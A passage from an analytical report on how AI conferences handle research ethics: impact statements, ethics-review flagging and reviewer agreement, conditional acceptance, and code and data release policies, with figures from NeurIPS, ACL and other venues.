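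The vast majority of submitters spent under two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Almost half did not find it challenging. More than 75% believed that the statements did not affect decisions on papers, and almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Most of those who spent less than an hour still had their papers accepted, so an author who noticed this would have little reason to spend longer the next year.

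Some respondents valued being made to think about the effects of their research. Others felt unqualified, or treated the task as a joke or a burden. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Another expected the statements to become a formality, since authors could look to previous years' papers for "inspiration".

When asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples. Examples show authors what a good statement looks like, but they also give them text to copy. ICML went furthest in providing such text, and in its example the authors discuss no consequences of their work.

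### When the statement became optional

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, looked for impact statements in the 2021 NeurIPS papers. Authors could now discuss impact anywhere in a paper, so the researchers wrote software that searched each paper, and any supplement in PDF form, for five phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". They found at least one of the phrases in 768 of 2,334 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, authors had written a statement for 90% of papers.

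The two figures measure different things, but the fall is too large to be an artefact of that difference. Ashurst and colleagues counted the compulsory sections from 2020, leaving out those whose authors had declined to discuss anything. Liu and colleagues counted every paper that contained one of the phrases, even if the authors used it only to deny that theoretical work has any societal impact. In 2020, a short denial of that kind would usually have counted as an opt-out. Such denials appeared in 18 of the 231 statements that Liu and colleagues analysed closely, a random sample of the 768 they had found. Removing the same share from the full 768 would lower the 2021 figure to about 30%.

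An error in the other direction could be larger, because the software would have missed authors who discussed harm in other words. To check for this, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact. But if 22% of the 1,566 had discussed it, a sample of 12 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. The true figure for 2021 would then have been about 48%, barely half the 2020 level.

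The cause of the fall is harder to determine because NeurIPS made the statement optional, moved it inside the page limit and stopped asking about benefits, all in the same year. Authors who included a statement in the main text wrote slightly less than before, with a median of 113 words, which suggests that space mattered to some of them.

Even authors who discussed harm mostly left it to others to prevent. They wrote about malicious users in 33 of the 231 statements (14%), and about people applying the method wrongly or outside its intended setting in 41 (18%). Others left the problem to practitioners or future research, or argued that their paper added nothing to the known risks of its subfield. Although NeurIPS had asked only about harms, 84 statements (36%) covered benefits, usually alongside harms.

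In 26 statements (11%), authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in 5 (2.2%) they had carried one out. If the sample was representative, authors had acted in about 17 of the 2,334 accepted papers. Some proposals had little content. One group warned that someone might use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote only that this should be prevented. In one of the five cases where authors had acted, they had designed a more efficient algorithm to reduce the energy needed to train large models, though they might well have wanted one anyway.

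These numbers don't show that the other authors were negligent. Authors cannot control how others misuse a published method, and a proof may have no risks to mitigate. Nobody has worked out how many of the 231 papers posed a risk that their authors could have reduced.

### Music conferences

A music technology conference offers a rough check on whether the page limit discouraged authors from writing statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) studied ISMIR, a conference on analysing and retrieving music by computer. In 2024, ISMIR gave authors an optional extra page for ethics, so a statement took no space from the rest of the paper. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) included a statement, a slightly lower share than at NeurIPS in 2021. ISMIR is much smaller and has its own concerns, but this result suggests that extra space alone does not persuade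 most authors to write a statement.

Eight of the 37 papers did not really discuss consequences. In six of these, the authors reported only that an ethics board had approved the project. In the other two, they saw no ethical issues or only described who owned the data. In the remaining 29 papers, 22% of the total, authors raised harms such as copyright infringement (13 papers) and lost work for musicians and sound engineers (8). Only three mentioned the climate, though Barnett and colleagues thought it relevant to most of them.

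NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, 49 had one. But NIME asks authors for information on funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and most covered only those points, in a paragraph. Some discussed wider ethical questions elsewhere in the paper.

Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music with AI, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only 13 of the 25 had an ethics statement, and only two of those raised copyright infringement, compared with nearly half of the substantive statements at ISMIR. The researchers suspected that companies are wary of even acknowledging the problem, which would fit Prunkl and colleagues' prediction. The evidence is thin because the sample is small, the researchers chose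 nine of the papers themselves, and the papers did not all face the same submission rules. One of the more open groups disclosed that it had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify, but used its statement mainly to defend this as legal.

Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require a statement on an extra page and to publish good examples, among which they include one of their own. They suggest collecting statements when authors register their abstracts, to discourage last-minute writing. They also urge NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they consider tedious and invisible to readers. NeurIPS has partly dealt with the checklist's invisibility. In 2021 it only encouraged authors to publish the checklist if their paper was accepted, but in 2026 they must include it in the same PDF as the paper, after the appendices.

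### Copied text and ticked boxes

Nobody seems to have published a count of ICML papers that use the two ready-made sentences, or of stock answers at NeurIPS since 2024. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) repeats the charge that researchers often treat statements as a formality, but the studies it cites are from 2020 to 2023. The detailed NeurIPS figures are older still and come from authors' responses to the first two versions of a new rule, before ChatGPT existed. An author can now have a language model write a fluent 169 words in seconds, so a statement's length is even weaker evidence of effort.

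Counting checklist answers wouldn't help much either. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered "yes" because it included an impact statement, which said that the mostly theoretical work raised no societal or ethical concern. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) reached much the same conclusion about itself but answered "n/a", and gave a fuller reason, that it only analysed existing image generators and released no new model or data. A tally would count the first paper as having engaged with the question and the second as having avoided it.

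Theorists can state specific consequences of their work that readers could act on. For example, *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) warns in one sentence that someone might cite its mathematical bounds to certify a system as reliable instead of testing it on the task at hand.

### Proposals for better statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues recommended guidance on tracing a technical contribution to its social consequences, the step that researchers who develop general methods find hardest. They also suggested writing the statement early, while authors can still change the direction of their research. Prunkl and colleagues proposed prizes for good statements, access to ethics experts, and encouragement for authors to cite one another's statements, since researchers care about citations.

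In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try a language model assistant that reviewed their checklist answers. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), the assistant generally gave four to six specific points of feedback on each of 15 questions. Some authors improved their papers after using it, though the researchers could not show that it had caused the changes. Of the 52 authors who described problems with it, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Authors can use such an assistant to find thin answers, but they may also learn which phrases will satisfy a checker.

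Hullman, who had worked on the studies led by Nanayakkara and Liu, wanted to replace the free-form statement with a discussion of harm in the related-work section, where authors compare their paper with earlier research. Authors would cite scholars who had already criticised similar technology. She argued that those scholars have more relevant training than authors do and less reason to play down the harm. Authors also often write the related-work section early, and they already know that reviewers may penalise them for missing relevant work.

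Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact requirements rest on the idea that authors are uniquely placed to foresee harm before anyone uses their work. Hullman agreed that authors know the details of their work best, but thought this did little to fix their incentives or lack of training.

A commenter on the post raised a stronger objection, that authors would search for any critical paper at the deadline and then copy the same citations from one another for years, however poor the original. The commenter also predicted that critics would race to publish the first critique of each new technique, because everyone would have to cite it, and that novel research would have no critics to cite. The commenter argued that empty statements only waste time, whereas empty citations would also reward bad scholarship. Hullman was less pessimistic and expected that researchers doing low-risk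 work could still decline to discuss impacts. If most did, there would be fewer junk citations, but also less discussion of harm.

The same commenter asked for evidence that impact statements do anything, and proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers and comparing their effects on society a year later. Hullman replied that she was only suggesting how to make the requirement less painful if conferences kept it, not defending it. NeurIPS could run such a trial, since it has already assigned papers at random to duplicate committees. Measuring the outcome would be much harder, because someone would have to judge how much harm thousands of papers had done. Hullman's own idea would be easier to test. Researchers could ask some authors for a separate statement and others for a discussion within related work, then compare what they wrote.

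## Choosing papers for ethics review and deciding what happens to them

Impact statements and checklists contain only what authors choose to disclose, so conferences also need other people to look for harm. Because no conference has enough ethics specialists to read every submission, technical reviewers and area chairs flag the papers that worry them, and ethics reviewers read only those. NeurIPS piloted this system in 2020 on papers that were likely to be accepted, and extended it to every flagged paper in 2021.

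### The procedure at NeurIPS in 2026

Every NeurIPS reviewer must answer a question about ethics on the review form. Reviewers with no concern, or only a very minor one, tick a box to say so. Those who want a specialist's opinion tick one or more of eight areas, such as privacy, discrimination or human rights, and the paper goes to ethics review. If a concern is clear, major and needs no specialist, as with a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier, the reviewer ticks another box, explains the concern in the ordinary review and alerts the area chair.

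NeurIPS tells reviewers to request an ethics review only if the concern would justify rejecting the paper if it were correct. Reviewers who request one should not also lower the paper's score before the ethics review. Area chairs must make sure that every questionable paper is flagged.

NeurIPS (2026) recruited volunteer ethics reviewers through an open call and asked each to review up to five papers, mainly between July 6 and 20, after the technical reviews were due. According to the NeurIPS timetable, area chairs wrote their first meta-reviews between July 13 and 22, so some may have had to advise authors before the ethics review arrived. Emergency ethics reviews, for papers flagged late, continued until August 13.

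In its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), NeurIPS asked ethics reviewers to judge whether the flagged concern was valid, whether the technical reviewers had missed any others, and whether the authors had done enough to reduce the risk. Authors did not have to eliminate it. Ethics reviewers could also suggest further precautions or conclude that there was no problem, which NeurIPS expected for some papers.

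ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* include invented examples of good and bad ethics reviews. One good review is of a paper whose authors lied to a website's moderators to get an account, copied users' private posts, and released them with the usernames attached. The reviewer names the two clauses of the code that this breaks, then asks the authors to document any permission they had and explain how they will remove personal information. In a bad one, the reviewer faults authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage, as if it applied everywhere.

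The authors see the ethics review, without the reviewer's name, and can reply to it. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider it when they discuss the paper, but the ethics reviewer has no vote. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds but have rarely done so. When they have, NeurIPS has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. It posts the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but posts ethics reviews only if the authors agree. This secrecy protects authors whose papers are flagged by mistake, but it also means outsiders know about the process mainly from what the organisers publish.

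### Which papers get flagged

In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 NeurIPS submissions (2.9%) for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that only one reviewer flagged the paper in 97% of these cases, and more than one did in the other eight. Usually, several people read the same paper and all but one saw nothing that needed a specialist.

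Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found much the same at ICLR. They read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers, chosen for variety. For most of these papers, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

A reviewer who alone flags a paper can still be right, perhaps because he or she knows more about medical data than the others. The 882 papers that went to two committees in the 2021 experiment are a better test of agreement. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, which is 7% of the 42 that at least one committee flagged.

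If each committee had picked its papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), and the chance of an overlap of three or more would have been about 1 in 50. So the committees were probably responding to something in the papers themselves. Still, each committee failed to flag about 87% of the papers the other flagged, whereas each failed to accept about half of the papers the other accepted.

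The overlap could be this small because the committees missed most of the papers with real problems or because they flagged many papers that had none. Bengio and colleagues found both kinds of error. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were poorly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which the form mistakenly listed as an ethics issue even though it was a matter for the program chairs.

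The program chairs found the missed papers only because they searched the submissions for keywords late in the process. Nobody had flagged these papers, some of which used deprecated datasets, while others were about surveillance or generating faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run such a search systematically and early. A search treats every paper the same way, unlike reviewers, but it finds only problems that someone has thought of in advance and that the paper's wording reveals, so searching for "facial recognition" will not find a paper whose authors underpaid their annotators.

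### Flags without reasons

The 2022 ethics review chairs also searched for keywords, and they had a new problem with incomplete flags. Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but gave no category of concern for 115 of them, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Someone had to read all 115 to work out what the problem might be, and 103 had no apparent problem.

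The following year, NeurIPS made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern. Reviewers in the main and datasets tracks flagged 502 papers, 3.77% of all submissions. NeurIPS (2023) was "heartened" that fewer dataset papers were flagged even though submissions to that track had more than doubled, and saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

Whether the number of flagged dataset papers fell depends on which official count for 2022 is right. Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in all. The 2023 post gives 362 and 112 for the same year, or 474, and neither post explains the difference. The number of flagged dataset papers fell from 112 to 107 by the later count, but rose from 81 to 107 by the earlier one. The proportion of dataset papers flagged fell by either count, from 25% or 18% to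 11%. But reviewers might flag fewer papers because they understand the instructions, because they are paying less attention, or because the papers are better.

The 2023 post also reports that the share of flagged main-track papers with concerns about discrimination and bias rose from 13.0% to 33.7%. NeurIPS seems to have calculated the second figure by dividing the 2023 count of 122 papers by the 2022 total of 362. Dividing by the 2023 total of 395 gives 30.9%. Some of the remaining increase probably comes from the new form, which no longer let reviewers leave the area of concern blank, as they had for 80 papers in 2022.

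Conferences on language technology have had the same trouble. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), who were ethics chairs at ACL Rolling Review, complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a "huge majority" of the service's flags came without the required justification. Some reviewers had typed "None" or "No ethical concerns". Many others had flagged a paper for lacking an ethics section, which was optional. The chairs also explained that a paper doesn't need an ethics review merely because its authors employed annotators, worked on medicine or law, or wrote about ethics.

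### Sorting the flags

Sending every flagged paper to specialists wastes their time if most flags are unfounded. The five program chairs of ICLR 2023 went through 190 flagged papers themselves and divided up the work. According to ICLR, the chairs handled suspected plagiarism, as well as models that might be biased but had not been deployed and posed no immediate harm. They sent the ethics committee papers that put human subjects at risk, papers containing offensive language, and anything else that was hard to settle. If authors seemed to have no right to their data, the case went to senior organisers and the conference's lawyers. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail.

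ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 and added lower-scoring papers only if they might still be accepted. In 2021, NeurIPS had instead reviewed every flagged paper so that rejected authors would get advice too. That required 105 ethics reviewers, whose expertise did not match the flags well. Ninety-two of them knew about discrimination and bias, which had been flagged in 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, which had been flagged in 28.

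Sorting by hand gets harder as more papers are flagged. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 5.6% of that year's submissions and nearly six times the number that the five chairs sorted in 2023. ICLR's retrospective on 2026 doesn't report how many of the flagged papers had an ethics review. The NeurIPS program chairs did not mention ethics review in their long account of the 2025 process, and the conference doesn't seem to have published counts for 2024 or 2026.

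ACL's conferences have been more open. At ACL 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). About ten more got brief comments from the chairs, and about 20 were withdrawn or desk-rejected. For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of 48 hours for screening flagged papers and called for at least 150 active ethics reviewers.

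### How far ethics reviewers agree

Once a paper reaches the specialists, luck plays a smaller part. In 2021, 202 NeurIPS papers had two ethics reviews each. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least one of the two reviewers saw no ethical issue in 61% of these papers. In 58% of those cases the other reviewer saw none either, and in 42% the other reviewer disagreed. The full breakdown follows from these figures:

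| What the two ethics reviewers concluded | Calculation | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 100% − 61% | 39% |
| Neither saw an issue | 61% × 58% | 35% |
| They split | 61% × 42% | 26% |

The two reviewers therefore agreed on about 74% of papers. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, just as two tossed coins match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 100% minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

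This calculation assumes that both reviewers in a pair saw an issue at the same rate, because the published figures don't give separate rates. The shared rate is 39% plus half of 26%, or about 52%. Two people who answered at random at that rate would agree on about 50% of papers (0.52² + 0.48²). Kappa is then (0.744 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.49. Even if one reviewer in each pair had been the stricter one in every split, kappa would rise only to 0.52. The sample size adds more uncertainty, since with 202 papers the true figure could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

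The ethics reviewers' kappa of 0.49 means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The same formula gives 0.11 for the two committees' ethics flags and about 0.34 for their acceptance decisions, using the disagreement rate that Beygelzimer and colleagues reported for the latter. These comparisons are loose, because kappa tends to be low for rare events such as flags and because the first figure compares individuals while the other two compare committees. But the gap between 0.49 and 0.11 is wide enough to suggest that a paper's treatment depends more on whether anyone flags it than on which ethics reviewers it gets. Organisers who want fairer results would probably gain more from improving how papers are selected for ethics review than from giving ethics reviewers more training.

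Ethics reviewers disagreed more often about whether authors had dealt with a problem. For 82% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer thought the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In 43% of those cases, the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately, so the reviewers disagreed on about 35% of these papers. Authors who received conflicting reviews would have struggled to know what to change.

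### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. These covered 50 papers, including every accepted paper that had been through ethics review. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, so the sample mainly shows how ethics reviewers treated accepted papers.

In 67 of the 96 reviews (70%), the reviewer raised a question that required judgement, such as whether a voice-conversion tool could help racists harass people. In 21 (22%), the reviewer pointed to a breach of policy, such as missing details about approval for an experiment.

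In 49 reviews (51%), reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 (27%) they asked them to do something towards reducing it. Reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in 64 reviews (67%) and removing it in only 6 (6%). In one of those six, the reviewer wanted authors to drop experiments on predicting whether a face is attractive. In another, the reviewer suggested deleting an example of an attack. Authors could follow most of the advice by writing another paragraph, and even some of the advice on reducing harm was only to discuss possible defences further.

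Ethics reviewers were sometimes reluctant to hold one group of authors responsible for a problem shared by their whole field. In 14 reviews, they described the problem as common to the paper's subfield. One reviewer argued against rejecting a paper that used questionable image datasets because the datasets were already well established. Another took the opposite view of a method that needed a great deal of data. Its authors had replied, in effect, that every other method does too, and the reviewer thought this did not address the concern. The first view is fairer to individual authors, but if every ethics reviewer took it, no one would have to address problems that the whole field shares.

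Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. They also defended their work. In 15 replies they pointed to its benefits, in 12 they narrowed the situations in which anyone should use it, and in 11 they corrected the reviewer. One group promised to replace a withdrawn dataset and said they had used it only because an earlier ICLR paper had.

Across all the main-track ethics reviews that year, published or not, authors replied to 140 of 452, or 31%. Excluding the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reply rate was about 24%, though the two groups of researchers may have counted shared replies differently. Nearly all of the remaining reviews concerned rejected papers. Authors could see their technical scores before the ethics reviews arrived, and those with poor scores had little to gain by replying.

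### From advice to decisions

Very few papers have been rejected for ethical reasons alone. At NeurIPS 2021, the main track made its acceptance of eight papers conditional for ethical reasons and eventually published all eight. The program chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. The separate datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the process late, rejected one of its ten flagged papers partly on ethical grounds.

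Flagged papers did worse than submissions overall. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20% overall. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them, so the flags may not have caused the difference.

In the 2022 datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. The ethics chairs rated the problems in the other 31 as minor in two cases, serious in 25 and severe in four. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the four severe cases, and left the decision to the track's chairs.

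Reviewers for the 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL) flagged 156 papers for ethics review. The two ethics chairs, Emily Bender and Karën Fort, asked for reasons where reviewers had given none and ended up with 113 papers to review. The 38 members of their committee came from 22 countries, and none reviewed a paper from their own country, which reduced the risk of reprisals. The chairs made recommendations only on the 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting 4.

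*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the program chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and later rejected one of them. Under the conditions in a sample letter, the authors had to discuss what deploying their technology would mean, who would be hurt if it failed, whether it worked equally well for marginalised groups, and which malicious uses regulators should know about. They could meet all of these conditions by adding text to the paper.

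| Conference | Flagged papers | Papers given an ethics review | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 113 | 7 | 1 of the 7 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 | 5 | None |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36, perhaps only recommended | 10, perhaps only recommended |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | None | None |

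The last two rows come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in to help their successors estimate the work (EACL is the association's European conference). The table mixes recommendations with final decisions, so the figures for ACL 2025, which look much stricter than the rest, may not be comparable with them. It lists the ethics chairs' recommendations for NAACL 2021. It also lists two rejections for EMNLP 2023, another of the association's conferences, but according to a note beside them, no paper was rejected for ethical reasons in the end.

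ACL 2024 is the only conference in this group to have reported what happened to papers at each level of severity. Authors who use ACL Rolling Review get their reviews first and then decide whether to commit the paper to a particular conference. They committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues to ACL, but only 7 of the 26 with serious ones. An unfavourable ethics review may have put some authors off, but the papers with serious issues may also have had worse technical reviews or gone to another conference. The ethics chairs could only repeat their advice on the seven papers, and ACL rejected four and accepted three based on the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations.

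Official counts of ethical rejections leave out papers that technical reviewers marked down for ethical reasons. On the NeurIPS scale for 2026, for example, "unaddressed ethical considerations" are grounds for the lowest score. At ACL's main conference in 2021, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review. The ethics chairs let the decision stand because they did not want to establish that only their committee could reject papers on ethical grounds. In line with this view, ACL's recommendations include the goal of making ethics a normal part of every review.

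### The dispute over research on people

At NAACL 2021, the program chairs and the ethics chairs disagreed about whether a conference should judge research on human subjects. The ethics committee had objected to how some researchers used people's data or paid their annotators, even though those researchers said an institutional review board had approved their projects.

Hakkani-Tur and colleagues, the program chairs, thought the boards were better placed to decide. A board has trained members and may spend weeks or months discussing a study with the researchers before it starts, whereas a conference has a few weeks to judge many finished studies. At their conference, authors had little chance to explain themselves. The program chairs wanted conferences to check only that the proper oversight took place. They had similar doubts about disputes over websites' terms of service, in which the committee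 cited one passage and the authors another, and suggested leaving these to institutions' lawyers.

The ethics chairs replied that a board decides whether researchers may carry out a study, whereas a conference decides whether to publish it. The program chairs considered these essentially the same question. That is true when a study mistreats its participants, but a board's main purpose is to weigh a study's risks and benefits. The program chairs conceded that boards sometimes do not understand the full implications of AI research. A board could approve an experiment that does not harm its volunteers but produces a tool for identifying dissidents.

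Hakkani-Tur and colleagues proposed that ACL run a permanent ethics review board for researchers who don't have access to one. They expected this to cost less than having volunteers review every flagged paper at every conference.

### Teaching or enforcing

The organisers of these early ethics reviews chose to teach authors rather than punish them. Bengio and colleagues called the 2021 process "educational, not prohibitive". Luccioni and colleagues argued against penalties because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. Bender and Fort wrote that it made no sense to sort papers into wholly ethical and wholly unethical ones, and that no process could catch every paper that someone might consider unethical.

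The flagging data strengthen their case. Of the 23 papers flagged in 2021, 20 were flagged by only one of the two committees. If NeurIPS had rejected every flagged paper, authors could fairly have complained that they were being punished for bad luck in the assignment of reviewers.

Authors can ignore advice that carries no consequences. Liu and colleagues report that in 2021 organisers verified that authors had followed an ethics review only when acceptance was conditional on it. NeurIPS accepted roughly 42 flagged papers that year (16% of 265), so for about 34 of them nobody had to check, though some of those had no problem to fix. EMNLP 2022 accepted 15 papers conditionally and another 29 with specific comments on ethics but no check on whether the authors complied. Nishi and colleagues found that authors whose papers ICLR rejected often made concessions to reviewers and then left them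 out of the next version.

Authors have usually complied when acceptance depended on it, in all eight cases at NeurIPS 2021 and six of seven at NAACL. Compliance is high partly because chairs set conditions that they believe authors can meet in a few weeks, and because NeurIPS changed its one hopeless case to a rejection. The conditions that are easiest to meet and check require only more text. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues admitted that some authors would have needed to rethink the research itself.

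Conditional acceptance is still the best available tool for most confirmed problems. The venue rejects the paper only if its authors fail to fix something specific, so a careful author whose paper is flagged by bad luck has to do some extra work but can still publish. Conditional acceptance does nothing for papers that are rejected anyway, and it takes time and people. ACL recommends setting aside two to three weeks for ethics review alone, and someone must then read the revised papers before the publication deadline.

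Ethics reviewers' advice also has to reach the people who decide which papers to accept. At EACL 2026, 49 papers went through ethics review and none was accepted conditionally. The ethics chair first met the program chairs after the acceptance notices had gone out, and so could not say whether the reviews had influenced any decisions.

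## Setting rules for releasing code, data and models

Conferences ask authors to release the code and data behind a paper, and sometimes the trained model. They introduced these rules to make research reproducible, so that other people can repeat an experiment and get the same result. Outsiders can also search the released materials for errors and bias, but anyone who wants to misuse them can download them too.

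### What NeurIPS requires and what it encourages

For the main track of its 2026 conference, NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and data with the paper, in an anonymous file of up to 100 megabytes. The file should include the code for training and testing the system and a list of any other software it needs. Ideally, a reviewer could run the code without changes. If not, the authors must explain why. For example, the experiment may need special hardware.

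NeurIPS advises researchers who release a new dataset to put it in a repository that will preserve it for the long term. They should give it a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, so that people can still find it if its web address changes. They should also describe it in a standard format and state its licence and any limits on access. NeurIPS calls these best practices, but it asks authors who cannot follow them to explain why.

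NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. The copy attached to *probly* (2026) includes a question on whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with the exact commands needed to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer "no", and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems).

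Answering "no" to the separate question about reproducibility is riskier. Under the wording in *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning* (2025), reviewers will view that answer unfavorably, and every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Authors can do this without releasing code, for instance by describing a method in full or hosting a model that others can query.

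NeurIPS is stricter in its Evaluations and Datasets track, where the dataset or software is often the contribution itself. The track was called Datasets and Benchmarks until this year (NeurIPS, 2026). Dataset authors must supply a valid Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a form that software can read. NeurIPS desk-rejected submissions that clearly had none. All reviewers and chairs must also be able to access the data from the time of submission without having to ask the authors personally. NeurIPS recommends four hosting services that generate the basic Croissant file automatically, namely Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML.

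Authors then add what NeurIPS calls responsible AI metadata, covering the dataset's limitations, known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), offered an online editor for this and warned that reviewers would see a flag on any submission missing the metadata. The metadata is close to an impact statement for datasets, except that software checks that the links work and the fields are present. Reviewers judge whether the answers are adequate. Authors can fix small faults when they reply to reviews, but NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper with placeholder text.

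| | Main track | Evaluations and Datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Encouraged | Required for reusable tools; other authors must justify leaving it out |
| New datasets | Lasting repository, identifier and licence encouraged | Access for reviewers and a valid Croissant file required |
| Social and ethical documentation | Checklist answers | Responsible AI metadata for datasets |
| Possible result of withholding | Rejection only if the code is central or the work cannot be reproduced | Desk rejection, or rejection if reviewers cannot assess the claims |

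The database conference VLDB requires authors to submit code, according to *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), a proposal for checking experimental results. ICPR, a pattern recognition conference, awards a badge for reproducible work, but it only considers papers it has already accepted, so the badge cannot affect acceptance decisions.

### Whether authors release more because of the rules

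NeurIPS introduced its code policy in 2019, a year before the first impact statements. If an accepted paper presented a new algorithm, NeurIPS expected its authors to release their code by the final deadline, but did not require it. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that 74.4% of papers had code by that deadline, up from under 50% the year before.

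The policy may not have caused the whole rise. NeurIPS also introduced a reproducibility checklist that year and ran a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. At ICML, which had encouraged authors to submit code and promised to consider it in decisions, 67% of final papers had code in 2019. No group of NeurIPS authors worked under the old rules, so nobody can separate the policy's effect from the general trend. Some authors also overstated what they had provided. About 40% claimed to have supplied code when they first submitted, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved.

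A longer series suggests that much of the rise would have happened anyway. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%. At NeurIPS, the share rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and by 4.9 points a year afterwards.

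Coakley and colleagues made the same comparison for seven kinds of information, including code, data and a description of the hardware, at each of the five conferences. Of the 35 trends, only 15 were steeper after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guidance. If the checklists had made no difference, about half would have been steeper by chance. The researchers concluded that authors were already moving towards openness before conferences formally asked for it.

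Their method could miss some real effects. They compared how fast sharing grew before and after each checklist, so a single jump in the year of the change, like the one at NeurIPS in 2019, might not show up as a steeper trend. Growth also has to slow as sharing approaches 100%, and the later trend for ICML covers only two years. Their result is good evidence against a lasting acceleration, but much weaker evidence against a one-time increase.

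Hardware reporting was the exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware had been growing by 0.8 points a year, and after the checklist it grew by 11.7. The trend became steeper at all five conferences, though only moderately at most of them. Authors can describe their hardware in one sentence and have little reason to hide it, so many may need only a reminder. Growing interest in the cost of computing may also have contributed.

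Conferences on language technology introduced their own reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found that authors reported eight of ten items more often after its introduction. But the 2018 figures came from researchers reading the papers, while the later figures came from authors describing their own work, so some of the apparent improvement may be exaggeration.

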